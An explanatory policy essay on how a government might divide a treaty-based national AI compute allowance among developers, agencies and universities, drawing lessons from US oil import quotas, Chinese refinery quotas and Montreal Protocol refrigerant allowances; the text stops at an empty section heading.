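# Dividing a national compute allowance among firms, government and researchers

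## What a national compute allowance is and the ways to divide one

A national compute allowance is the total computing power that a state may use for artificial intelligence (AI) under an international agreement. No state has one today, but researchers who fear the consequences of advanced AI have proposed several kinds of international limit. If governments ever agreed on one that covered whole countries, each would have to decide how much computing power its companies, ministries and universities could use. Governments have made similar decisions about oil import rights, refrigerant gases, carbon permits, radio frequencies, wartime metals and time on supercomputers.

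"Compute" is the usual AI term for computing power. Developers use it for training, which sets the billions of numbers inside a model by passing large quantities of data through it, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Frontier developers are the firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train models at or near the most capable level. They need very large amounts of compute for training, and more compute has so far tended to produce more capable models. Would-be regulators are also interested in compute because it depends on expensive physical chips that only a few companies can make.

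### Units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as a multiplication. Engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip or a cluster of connected chips in FLOP per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats total FLOP as a rough proxy for what a model may be able to do, and FLOP per second as a measure of what a cluster could train.

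Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip, instead of simply counting them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants a long halt to the development of more capable AI.

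The amount of computation a chip performs is its speed multiplied by the time it runs. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed in an 8-bit format need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, one H100 performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, and 100,000 perform about 3 × 10²⁷. A national allowance could therefore be set as a stock of chips, counted in H100-equivalents, or as a quantity of FLOP per year. A stock would be easier to check, since inspectors can count chips. Checking a yearly quantity would require some kind of meter on the chips.

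### Limits on a run, a cluster or a nation

An agreement could set its limit at any of three levels. A run limit caps the FLOP used to train one model. A cluster limit caps the speed of one connected set of chips. A national total caps all the compute in the country.

A national total has to be divided because whatever one laboratory uses is no longer available to the others. Limits on individual training runs or clusters apply to each one separately, so they don't need dividing. For example, a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete some 3,000 training runs of just under 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run would permit all of them, whoever carried them out.

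### What current proposals contain

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four concentrate on how states would verify compliance and don't specify numbers. The four that set thresholds are the texts by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table below gives their main thresholds. Its conversions into H100-equivalents assume that each chip performs 989 trillion operations per second.

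| Proposal | Training run: banned above | Training run: licensed or monitored above | Cluster: banned above | Cluster: licensed or monitored above | National total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100-equivalents | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100) | none |
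| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 100,000) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000) | none |

The run limits differ by a factor of a thousand, which affects what a national total would divide if someone added one. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the size of runs that developers had already completed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Frontier training would stop under their draft, and claimants would compete for capacity to run existing models and train small ones. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP leaves much more room for large training runs, so dividing the national total would directly affect the race between developers.

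Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison has no row for a national total. Their catalogue of policies includes caps on chip production and licences for developers, but no auction of compute permits. They left out works that propose only a single policy or deal only with institutions, so they would have excluded a stand-alone scheme for a national total or for tradable permits. Their comparison therefore supports only the claim that the fullest current plans for an international agreement work by limiting runs and clusters.

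These plans therefore include little on how a country should divide compute among its domestic users. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state promises not to conduct training above the ban's threshold or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must sit in a declared and monitored facility. Chips may stay in private ownership, though owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Chip sales within and between member states carry a presumption of approval. The articles on training and chips would thus leave the distribution of hardware to the market, while inspectors monitor its use.

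One clause in that draft could make AI chips scarce. It lets the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit the world's yearly output of AI chips to a level that allows the replacement of old ones and "modest expansion for approved applications". If the Council did so, someone would have to decide which buyers got the new chips, and the clause contains no rule for that decision.

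Al Ramiah and colleagues propose something closer to a national quantity that a state divides. Under an international agreement, countries or blocs such as the United States, the European Union and Taiwan would allot production quotas for high-performance chips to their domestic manufacturers. The proposal is modelled on the yearly production quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances and on the output targets of the oil producers' group OPEC. The quotas would go to chipmakers, however, so users would still compete for whatever the makers sold. The same paper describes a tool that could divide compute among users. Under "offline licensing", each chip receives a budget of FLOP and, once that is used up, stops or slows down until an authority issues a new licence. A version in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, might be ready within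 a year, though a well-resourced owner could tamper with it. A government that capped the total of the budgets it issued would be administering a national compute allowance.

Negotiators might end up wanting a national total for several reasons. A developer can split a large training run into many small ones that each stay under a run limit, as Al Ramiah and colleagues concede. A limit on training also leaves inference unrestricted, and Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that models which can automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. Two rivals might also care more about each other's total computing power than about any single run.

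However, enforcing a national total requires a complete count of the country's compute. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think satellites reliably reveal data centres only above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and they cannot rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 if a state deliberately hides them. Breaking a run limit takes a large cluster in one place or an elaborate evasion, but a country could exceed a national total just by leaving enough small clusters undeclared. A total would also restrict both harmless and dangerous work, while the run limits in these proposals try to avoid restricting harmless work.

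### Where diplomacy stands

No government is publicly negotiating any of these limits. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have so far only discussed accidents. After President Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Analysts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA expected the two countries to set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but not to agree on comprehensive governance of AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told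 a council panel that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, around the Asia-Pacific summit. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that he expected the dialogue to cover the exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release, and that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported these remarks and noted that in September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed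 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A fourth meeting that year was due in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of the measures in these accounts limits anyone's computing power. Scher and colleagues do not claim that the political will for their treaty exists, and they sketch a staged route that begins with confidence-building and transparency. An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods would fit the start of that route, but they would equally suit a relationship that never goes further.

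### Who would claim a share

Frontier developers would ask for the most compute, in large blocks. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few chips can run the finished model. Because training needs so many chips at once, equal division is less fair than it looks. With a national allowance of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a single developer would finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. Five developers with 20,000 each would each need more than a year and a half, by which time a foreign rival might have pulled ahead. Splitting the allowance widely preserves more competitors but slows each of them down, which is one reason a single national project is appealing.

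Other firms include cloud companies, which own chips and rent them out; start-ups, which want to train models of moderate size; and banks, carmakers and hospitals, which mostly want to run models that someone else has trained. Many of them would notice a national allowance only through higher prices for AI services.

The armed forces and intelligence agencies are the hardest public bodies to fit into a national allowance. Scher and colleagues expect that these agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, and propose allowing less intrusive verification methods at sensitive sites. If a state persuaded its partners not to count military chips, its allowance would in effect cover only civilian use, and ministries would have a reason to move civilian work onto military chips. Civil agencies would also want capacity for weather forecasting, medical research and testing developers'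 models.

University researchers and public laboratories need far less compute and can rarely outbid anyone. One data centre in a sample that Koopmanschap and Barten cite on satellite detection was a small university cluster with a power capacity of half a megawatt. By their rule of thumb, that could power about 500 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the allowance in the example above.

### The scarcity rent

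These claims turn into a fight because a cap makes each permitted unit worth more than it costs. Economists call the difference a scarcity rent:

scarcity rent = (value of a unit under the cap − cost of supplying the unit) × quantity

The value here is what the marginal user, the last one who still obtains a unit, would pay. Suppose, with invented prices, that supplying one H100-equivalent for an hour costs $2, counting the chip, the building and the electricity. Without a cap, competition holds the price near $2 and there is no rent. If a cap holds the country to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 876 million chip-hours a year, and the marginal user would pay $5, the rent is ($5 − $2) × 876 million, about $2.6 billion a year. If the cap then falls by half and the marginal value rises to $9, the rent becomes $7 × 438 million, about $3.1 billion. A tighter cap can thus enrich the people who hold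 the shares, which may give them a reason to support it.

The rule for dividing the allowance determines who receives the rent. In the first example, a developer given a free 40 per cent share would collect over $1 billion a year. If the state sold the same shares, the money would go to the treasury. If a treaty capped chip output and governments did nothing further, buyers would bid up the price and the rent would go to the companies that design and make the chips. Users pay about $5 an hour in each case, provided that holders may rent capacity to others, because even a holder who received a share for free has no reason to charge less than the market price. A firm that could gain $1 billion a year also has reason to spend heavily on lobbying for it. Economists call such spending rent-seeking, and the American oil import quotas are the classic example.

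### Rules for dividing an allowance

Allocation by past use, or grandfathering, gives free shares in proportion to what each holder used before the cap. Officials choose a base period, measure everyone's use in it and scale the figures down to fit the allowance. If use in the base year came to 125,000 H100-equivalents and the allowance is 100,000, a developer that used 50,000 receives 40,000. A firm founded after the base year receives nothing and must buy from the others, if the rules allow it. Existing holders like this rule, and it disrupts the least. It may be hard to apply to AI because the chip registers that an agreement would create show who owns which chips, but many developers rent from cloud companies. A government would have to decide whether to credit past use to the cloud company or the developer. Announcing a base year in advance also gives everyone a reason to run their chips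 as hard as they can during it.

An auction sells shares to the highest bidders under published rules. With enough competing bidders, the price approaches the difference between value and cost, so the state collects most of the rent, and officials do not have to judge who deserves a share. Newcomers with money can enter from the first day, but universities lack the money to compete. A rich incumbent may also bid more than compute is worth to it to keep a rival small. Governments learned from selling radio frequencies that the seriousness of this danger depends on the auction's design.

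Under licence by merit, applicants explain what they would do with a share, and officials or expert reviewers choose among them by stated criteria. Science agencies hand out supercomputer time this way. The rule can favour projects that no market would pay for, and the winners keep the economic rent. The officials or reviewers must also judge research before anyone knows its results, and they may depend on the applicants for information.

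First come, first served is simpler. The office starts accepting requests on a set day and grants them in the order they arrive until the allowance runs out, which favors applicants who file quickly and prepare their paperwork well. Without a cap on each request, the first large developer to apply could take the whole allowance, so in practice the rule also needs a size limit, and the debate shifts to what that limit should be.

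A set-aside reserves part of the allowance for a named class of user, such as defence, science or new firms, and a conditional share lasts only as long as its holder meets stated requirements. Both can be combined with the rules above. A state might reserve 15 per cent for defence and 5 per cent for universities, auction the rest, and cancel the share of any buyer that failed a security inspection. A set-aside protects claimants who would lose an open contest, but it requires a political decision on how large the reserve should be and what happens to any unused part. A condition gives the state continuing influence over the holder if the threat to withdraw the share is believable. The FLOP budgets that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe would make withdrawal technically easy, since a regulator need only decline to renew them. They imagine renewals that depend on current risk, legal status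 or compliance with safety protocols. A government might still be unwilling to refuse renewal to its leading developer.

Any of these rules also has to work when the allowance shrinks. According to Barnett, estimates of algorithmic progress imply that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. If negotiators wanted to hold capability constant, even the low estimate would mean cutting the national total to a ninth of its size within two years, unless restrictions on research slowed the trend. Percentage shares would shrink with the total without new decisions, but a government that had promised fixed numbers of chips would have to break its promises or buy back the shares.

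### Four questions for every case

No state has divided a compute allowance, so the evidence has to come from how other scarce goods were divided. Asking the same questions about each case makes the cases easier to compare. One question is who gets the shares, since the result often differs from the written rule, especially after exemptions and appeals. Another is whether the rent goes to the holders, their customers, the treasury, or the lawyers and lobbyists who fought over it.

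Whether newcomers can enter depends on whether holders may sell their shares, how long shares last and whether any of the allowance is reserved for entrants. For frontier AI, entry is mostly a question of competition, because a few firms already hold the chips and a rule that freezes their positions could make a temporary lead permanent.

The methods also differ in how much discretion they give officials. An auction under published rules leaves them little once bidding starts, while licensing by merit leaves them a great deal. Discretion lets a state attach safety or security demands to a share, but it also lets officials reward friends and gives every developer a reason to befriend them.

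## Oil import tickets in the United States, 1959 to 1973

From 1959 to 1973, the Mandatory Oil Import Program capped United States oil imports and gave import rights, which the industry called tickets, free of charge, mainly to domestic refiners. Its administrators had to divide these valuable rights among rich incumbents, small firms and firms that had never imported oil, and economists later worked out who got the money.

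The United States exported more oil than it imported until 1948. Large finds in Venezuela and the Middle East then made foreign oil cheaper than American oil, even after shipping costs. Kellam's *Regulation of Oil Imports* (1961) describes how this split the industry. Independent producers, who drilled at home, said they needed enough production and profit to keep searching for new fields. The majors, large companies with fields abroad, replied that domestic oil was getting harder to find and that security depended just as much on developing foreign sources. Both sides accepted some imports, but each wanted a level that favored its own production.

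### The voluntary limits

The Eisenhower administration began by asking companies to limit their oil imports voluntarily, and it had some precedent for expecting them to agree. In the early 1930s the larger companies cut their imports by a quarter under President Hoover's influence, though Kellam suggests that the threat of higher taxes and tighter restrictions may have helped. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the law behind a later mandatory quota, but those companies kept their imports at about the same percentages.

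In 1955 the government asked oil companies to cut shipments from outside the Western Hemisphere by 7 per cent. Net imports rose because a number of companies began importing for the first time. A second voluntary programme, in 1957, set quotas that mostly followed past imports. According to TIME's *Oil Growing Glut*, the programme's administrator, Navy captain Matthew Carson, sought a 10 per cent reduction and turned down five companies that wanted larger quotas. One of them, Sinclair, argued that the ruling would force costly cutbacks in its plans to sell Venezuelan crude.

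This programme lasted until 1959. *The Mandatory Oil Import Quota Program* (Cicchetti and Gillen, 1973) gives four reasons for its collapse, taken from the legal scholar Kenneth Dam. The government could not enforce the limits, except by putting some pressure on its own suppliers, and many companies ignored them. The limits also made cheap foreign oil more attractive to everyone who lacked a quota. Granting the requests from newcomers and from existing importers who wanted more would have more than doubled the existing importers' volume.

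Another reason was that the programme covered only crude oil, so importers switched to refined and partly refined products. Imports of residual fuel oil, the heavy oil that power stations and large boilers burn, quadrupled between 1956 and 1958, and imports of unfinished oils rose by 6,700 per cent in a single year. The last reason was antitrust law. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers disliked competitors jointly holding back supply, and one company said it did not comply because it feared the antitrust laws.

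Rewarding past imports made the newcomer problem worse. Companies that had imported heavily before 1957 received profitable import rights, while those that had stayed with domestic oil received little or nothing. Cicchetti and Gillen think a voluntary scheme can survive only if participants consider the division fair, and they call this one arbitrary. The limits of the 1930s had depended on a group of large companies that feared Congress, but by the late 1950s too many other firms could profit by importing for a similar arrangement to hold.

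### How the tickets worked

President Eisenhower made the limits compulsory on 10 March 1959, on the ground that imports threatened national security. He capped imports east of the Rocky Mountains, where American wells had spare capacity, at about 9 per cent of demand. President Kennedy changed the cap in 1962 to 12.2 per cent of domestic production. This mattered later because the cap no longer rose with demand unless domestic production rose too. On the West Coast, where production was declining, imports could make up any shortfall in domestic and Canadian oil.

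The Interior Department gave the tickets for crude oil mainly to refiners. One explanation, according to the U.S. Tariff Commission's *World Oil Developments and U.S. Oil Import Policies* (1973), is that refiners were easy to identify and were practically the only users of crude. A refiner's allotment depended on how much oil it processed, on a sliding scale that favoured small plants. In 1969 a refiner east of the Rockies received tickets for 19.5 per cent of its first 10,000 barrels a day, 11 per cent of the next 20,000, 7 per cent of the next 70,000, and 3 per cent of the rest.

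The official value of a ticket that year was $1.30 a barrel. A refinery that processed 10,000 barrels a day received 1,950 tickets, worth $2,535 a day, or about 25 cents a barrel processed. A refinery that processed 300,000 received 1,950 + 2,200 + 4,900 + 6,000 = 15,050 tickets, worth $19,565 a day, or only about 6.5 cents a barrel.

| Oil processed (barrels a day) | Tickets a day | Tickets as a share of oil processed | Value per barrel processed |
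|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,950 | 19.5% | 25.4 cents |
| 30,000 | 4,150 | 13.8% | 18.0 cents |
| 100,000 | 9,050 | 9.1% | 11.8 cents |
| 300,000 | 15,050 | 5.0% | 6.5 cents |

Thirty separate refiners of 10,000 barrels each would have received 58,500 tickets between them, nearly four times as many as the single large one.

Many refiners who received tickets were far inland and had no practical use for foreign oil. The rules forbade them to sell their tickets but allowed them to swap. If, for example, foreign crude cost $2.50 a barrel at the coast and similar domestic crude cost $3.80, an inland refiner with a ticket could buy a foreign barrel and trade it to a coastal refiner for domestic crude near its own plant. It would gain close to $1.30, less whatever the coastal refiner kept. Everyone in the business could tell from the terms of the swaps what a ticket was worth. Dam argues, and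 the Tariff Commission repeats, that swaps were allowed and sales banned because politicians did not want to admit publicly that they were giving away something with a price.

Swapping also let foreign oil go to the refineries best placed to use it, whoever held the tickets, so the division of tickets mostly determined who got the money.

### Who gained and who paid

Ticket holders received the scarcity rent. In 1970 the 12.2 per cent cap allowed about 1.22 million barrels a day into the region east of the Rockies. If every barrel had carried a ticket worth $1.30, the tickets would have been worth about $580 million a year.

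Consumers paid far more than that, because the cap also raised the price of domestic oil. The Cabinet Task Force on Oil Import Control, which President Nixon set up in 1969, put the extra cost to consumers at about $5 billion for that year. Cicchetti and Gillen put it at $7.4 billion for 1970. For the region east of the Rockies, they multiplied the gap between the average domestic price ($3.93 a barrel) and the average foreign price ($2.50) by the region's consumption of 12.8 million barrels a day. That gives about $6.7 billion for the year, and the West Coast adds $720 million. On these figures, more than ten dollars went to the wider oil industry through higher prices for every dollar that could have gone to ticket holders.

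They also estimated a social cost of $3.5 billion, which counts wasted resources and lost consumption but not money that moved from one group to another. This estimate is less certain. Half of it is the value of lost consumption, which they calculated by assuming that demand responds to price as strongly as supply does. They also assumed that the price of foreign oil would have stayed the same if Americans had bought more. They warned against attributing the whole transfer to the quotas, because state limits on well output and a law reserving coastal shipping for American tankers also raised prices.

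Bohi and Russell, in *Continuity and Change in Oil Import Policy*, explain why a scheme this expensive lasted fourteen years. It kept prices from falling, so consumers saw no price rise that they could blame on it. Almost every organised interest got something: small refiners, inland refiners, refiners near the Canadian border, chemical companies, utilities in the north-east and the governments of the American islands.

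The large international companies did surprisingly badly. They owned the cheap oil abroad, so a limit on imports reduced their market, and the allocation rules then made them share the remaining imports with refiners who had never imported. Bohi and Russell found that officials resolved virtually every controversy against the original major importers. These companies had the most money and the longest import history, but they lost ground under free allocation once officials stopped dividing tickets by past imports.

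### The case for the small refiners

Cicchetti and Gillen object that the sliding scale favoured small refineries by a considerable margin, but it had a reasonable defence: the free share it gave small firms offset a handicap that the quota had helped create. Under the cap, an independent refiner without tickets had to buy domestic crude at the protected price, while a competitor with an import quota paid over a dollar less for part of its supply. Under the historical rule, those competitors were mostly the majors, which also produced oil, owned pipelines and could spread their costs over bigger plants.

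This argument justifies giving small refiners tickets, but it less clearly justifies giving them four times as many per barrel. The difference between the two refineries in the example is about 19 cents a barrel, and whether that matched or exceeded a small refiner's higher costs depended on the plant. Officials set the percentages without measuring the cost gap at each refinery and changed them from year to year. By February 1973 the first bracket had reached 21.7 per cent. A refiner also lost part of the benefit as it grew, because each additional barrel earned fewer tickets.

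The scale did keep some independent refiners in business that might otherwise have sold out to the majors, and a government that wants many competitors could reasonably pay something for that. A cash grant with a published cost would have let Congress decide how much to spend.

### Rent-seeking

A price gap of $1.30 a barrel gave companies a reason to try to influence the rules. The economist Anne Krueger named this behaviour "rent-seeking" in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) and pointed out that competition for import licences uses up real resources. Economists had usually treated the rent from a quota as a transfer from consumers to licence holders, so that the country as a whole lost only the gains from the trade that the quota prevented. But if ten firms each have an equal chance of a licence worth $1 million, each can justify spending up to $100,000 to win it.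 Together they may spend the whole million on lobbyists, paperwork and factories built only to qualify, which turns the transfer into a loss to the country.

Her examples were India and Turkey. She estimated the rents at about 7 per cent of India's national income in 1964, and those from Turkish import licences at about 15 per cent of that country's output in 1968. These figures measure the value of the rents. The conclusion that firms spent an equal amount to win them depends on the assumption that competition for licences is as open as competition in an ordinary market. Firms would spend less if there were few contestants, or if they knew that an official had already decided.

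The oil programme's historical minimums guaranteed each refiner a percentage of its last allocation under the voluntary programme. The guarantee started at 80 per cent, fell to 70 per cent by 1962 and ended at the close of 1970. No one could earn a larger minimum by spending money after the base period, so the rule mostly produced windfalls, though lobbying continued over how fast to phase it out.

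The Brownsville U-turn wasted resources directly. Oil that came overland from Mexico or Canada was exempt from the quota, but Mexico had no pipeline to the American market and trucking oil all the way made no sense. So tankers took Mexican oil to Brownsville in Texas, where it stayed under customs control. Trucks drove it across the bridge into Mexico and straight back, and officials recorded it as an overland import. Other tankers then carried it to the East Coast. Mexico's authorised quantity was 30,000 barrels a day, so at the 1969 ticket value the exemption was worth up to $39,000 a day. Officials interpreted "overland" more strictly in the north. Canadian oil going by rail to Ketchikan in Alaska lost the exemption because the rail cars crossed a short stretch of water by ferry, according to a passage of the Task Force's report reprinted in Knowledge Problem's *Politicized Implementation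 of U.S. Oil Import Quotas, 1959-1973*. The Brownsville arrangement ended when Mexico received a fixed quota of its own.

Chemical companies won tickets by arguing that expensive American oil was hurting their exports. Officials then had to define a petrochemical plant, and they defined it as one that turned more than 50 per cent of its inputs, by weight, into petrochemicals. A plant above that line got tickets for all its inputs, including those unrelated to petrochemicals, while a plant below it got none under this rule. A company just below the line therefore had a strong reason to change its mix of products, and one safely above it could add other work without losing tickets. Most of these plants did not use crude oil, so they swapped their tickets for the feedstocks they needed.

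From 1967 the government also gave extra crude quotas to refiners who made low-sulphur fuel oil, at first to reduce air pollution in Los Angeles. On the West Coast a refiner could import one more barrel of crude for each barrel of the cleaner fuel it made. The price gap there was about $1 a barrel in 1970, so the bonus amounted to a subsidy of about $1 for each barrel of cleaner fuel. The aim was sensible, but the subsidy never appeared in the federal budget, so no legislator had to vote for it, and every bonus gave another group an interest in keeping the price gap open.

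Some companies negotiated individual deals. Phillips Petroleum got permission to import 50,000 barrels a day into Puerto Rico and ship gasoline to the mainland, in return for investing around $220 million on the island. Others then asked for similar terms. In the Virgin Islands, Interior Secretary Stewart Udall chose Hess Oil over a rival, Coastal States Gas, without publishing his reasons. The Tariff Commission also describes an appeals board that could grant relief for hardship and explained its decisions in very general terms. Because companies often got neither a hearing nor a reasoned decision, it helped them more to know the officials than the rules.

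East of the Rockies, the cap in 1970 was 12.2 per cent of production, but Cicchetti and Gillen calculate that actual imports, including all exempt categories, came to 29.5 per cent.

### The Task Force and the end of the quotas

By 1969 oil producers resented the programme's special allocations, and consumer groups had started to notice its cost. Nixon's task force on oil imports, led by Labor Secretary George Shultz, included the secretaries of state, the treasury, defence, the interior and commerce. In November 1969 Shultz and the group's staff director, Philip Areeda, met the president. The Office of the Historian's *Notes on a Meeting of the Cabinet Task Force on Oil Import* (1969) includes Areeda's written arguments that inaction would prolong a charge on consumers, that the public would see it as a surrender to special interests, and that the government would lose credibility if it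 used "national security" to justify a favour to a powerful industry.

The majority reported in February 1970 and recommended replacing the quotas with a tariff. Anyone could import as much oil as they liked by paying a fixed charge per barrel, and the money would go to the Treasury. The tariff would make tickets, the sliding scale and the fights over how to define eligibility unnecessary. Cicchetti and Gillen later estimated that a tariff could raise about $4 billion in 1975 and still leave domestic producers with a protected price.

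The secretaries of the interior and commerce, Walter Hickel and Maurice Stans, dissented and wanted to keep quotas. They feared that the tariff plan would discourage exploration at home and leave the country more dependent on insecure foreign oil. They had a serious point, because a quota fixes the quantity of imports whatever happens to the price, whereas under a fixed tariff more foreign oil arrives if it gets cheaper. The Tariff Commission agreed that officials can design a tariff and a quota to protect producers equally, but only until supply or demand changes and the tariff rate has to be adjusted. Areeda worried that a tariff high enough to maintain the existing degree of restriction would give effective control of the price to Texas, whose regulators decided how much its wells could pump.

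Nixon made no major change. In his statement on receiving the report, he said that "reasonable men can and will differ" about its conclusions, and gave no other explanation. The Texas Observer (1970) wrote that the episode had exposed government advisory commissions as fakery.

Demand then outran American production, and the administration issued a series of proclamations to let in more oil. East of the Rockies, the import ceiling rose from 965,000 barrels a day in December 1971 to 2,025,000 in January 1973. Meanwhile, rising foreign taxes on oil and higher tanker rates narrowed the price gap between foreign and American oil. The Tariff Commission put the value of a ticket at $1.00 to $1.20 in July 1972, depending on the grade of crude. By mid-1973 foreign oil cost at least as much as American oil, and inland refiners' tickets had little exchange value.

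In April 1973 Nixon abolished the quotas and let anyone import oil for a licence fee. The government thus began charging for the right to import only when that right was worth almost nothing. Existing holders kept fee-free licences for roughly the volume they had been importing, to be phased out by 1980, and new refineries could get some of these licences. The special arrangements for Phillips, Hess and a few others continued as "long-term allocations".

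### China's crude import quotas

China also divides crude imports by quota, but it has used the quota to reward refiners for closing the kind of plant that the American sliding scale kept open. The big state oil companies import outside the quota. Since 2015 the government has let independent refiners, many of them small plants in Shandong province known as "teapots", use imported crude under yearly allotments. To qualify, a refiner had to scrap small and outdated units or build gas storage. The Ministry of Commerce set the ceiling for these non-state imports at 257 million tonnes for 2025, or about 5 million barrels a day, up from 243 million tonnes in 2024.

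Much of the quota added since the late 2010s has gone to new, much larger private complexes. Zhejiang Petrochemical can process about 800,000 barrels a day and Hengli, in Dalian, about 400,000. In Shandong, the authorities closed a group of small refineries to make room for Yulong, another 400,000-barrel-a-day plant, which started up in 2024. China also bans the resale of quotas, but refiners traded them anyway, and the government investigated the practice in 2021. Small plants whose quota was worth more than their refining had a reason to sell it.

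Governments can reshape an industry by making firms' shares depend on meeting state requirements. American officials used tickets to slow the decline of small refiners, while Chinese officials have used quotas to speed up the decline of theirs.

### From oil tickets to compute shares

A government that gave away compute shares would face the same pressure to define who deserves them. A reserve for medical AI or safety research would need a test of what counts, and a developer could arrange its accounts to pass, much as a chemical plant could move from 49 to 51 per cent. Compute may be harder to classify than oil, because inspectors can measure a fuel's viscosity, but the same chips can run a cancer model in the morning and train a chatbot in the afternoon.

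Swaps would also be hard to prevent. A university with a free share and a developer short of capacity could agree to a "research partnership" in which the developer uses the chips and gives the university free access to its models. If such deals are legal, free shares mainly give small holders money, and the compute tends to go to the frontier developers who will pay most for it. That may be acceptable, as it was for inland refiners. But a government that wants more firms to be able to train large models would have to restrict transfers, which would slow every developer's training runs. Small refineries did not have this problem, because they still made usable gasoline.

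The rule that ties shares to current activity would also work differently for compute. An American refiner could earn more tickets by processing more domestic crude, which the cap did not cover. A national compute allowance would cover all compute, so shares based on current use would largely reproduce last year's division. Running worthless jobs to inflate recorded use would also cost little, since an hour on an H100 takes perhaps 10 cents of electricity, while the right to an hour next year could be worth several dollars.

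The biggest difference between the oil quota and a compute allowance under an international agreement is who sets the cap. The United States set the oil quota itself, and its presidents amended it 24 times without asking anyone abroad. When a group complained, the easiest response was to let in more oil, so imports reached nearly 30 per cent despite a ceiling of 12.2 per cent. Under an international agreement, the country could give one claimant a larger share only by reducing someone else's or breaching the agreement. This should make exemptions harder to get, because rival developers would have a reason to oppose each one. It would also make the remaining shares more valuable and turn loopholes like Brownsville into a diplomatic problem.

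A ministry dividing compute could find it much harder to refuse the companies that train frontier models than the Interior Department found it to refuse Sinclair. The oil majors did poorly, but they faced thousands of domestic producers and many small refiners with friends in Congress, and Washington did not depend on any one major. Few companies train frontier models, and the armed forces may come to rely on particular ones.

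## Refrigerant gas allowances under the Montreal Protocol

The United States set its own ceiling on oil imports and raised it in response to complaints. For refrigerant gases, it accepted national ceilings under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides the permitted total among private firms. A national compute allowance would have the same legal form as the refrigerant ceilings.

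### CFC shares and the excise tax

Chlorofluorocarbons were the usual gases in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut them, and the United States ratified the treaty in 1988. The treaty based each country's limit on its 1986 level, and EPA divided the American total among companies the same way. A company with 30 per cent of the country's production in 1986 received 30 per cent of the production allowances for free, and could sell any it did not need. In *IGas Holdings, Inc., et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the appeals judge Pan (2025) cites a 1992 rule in which EPA still gave allowances to companies that had produced or imported the gases in the baseline years.

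A few chemical companies held most of the allowances, so they stood to collect most of the scarcity rent as the cap tightened. Congress responded in 1989 with an excise tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. The tax began in 1990 at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs and rose over time.

As an invented example, suppose a pound cost 60 cents to make and the cap raised its price to $2.50. The scarcity rent would be $1.90, and the tax would move $1.37 of it to the Treasury. Customers would still pay $2.50, because the cap would fix the quantity on sale. If Congress set the tax above $1.90, users would buy less than the cap allowed and the allowances would become worthless.

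A government could tax compute in the same way after giving the shares away. In the earlier example, with 876 million chip-hours a year and a rent of $3 an hour, a tax of $2 an hour would raise about $1.75 billion a year and leave the holders about $0.9 billion. The tax would recover much of the windfall without a dispute over who deserved the shares, though the legislature would have to adjust the rate as the rent changed.

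### A yearly quota for HFCs

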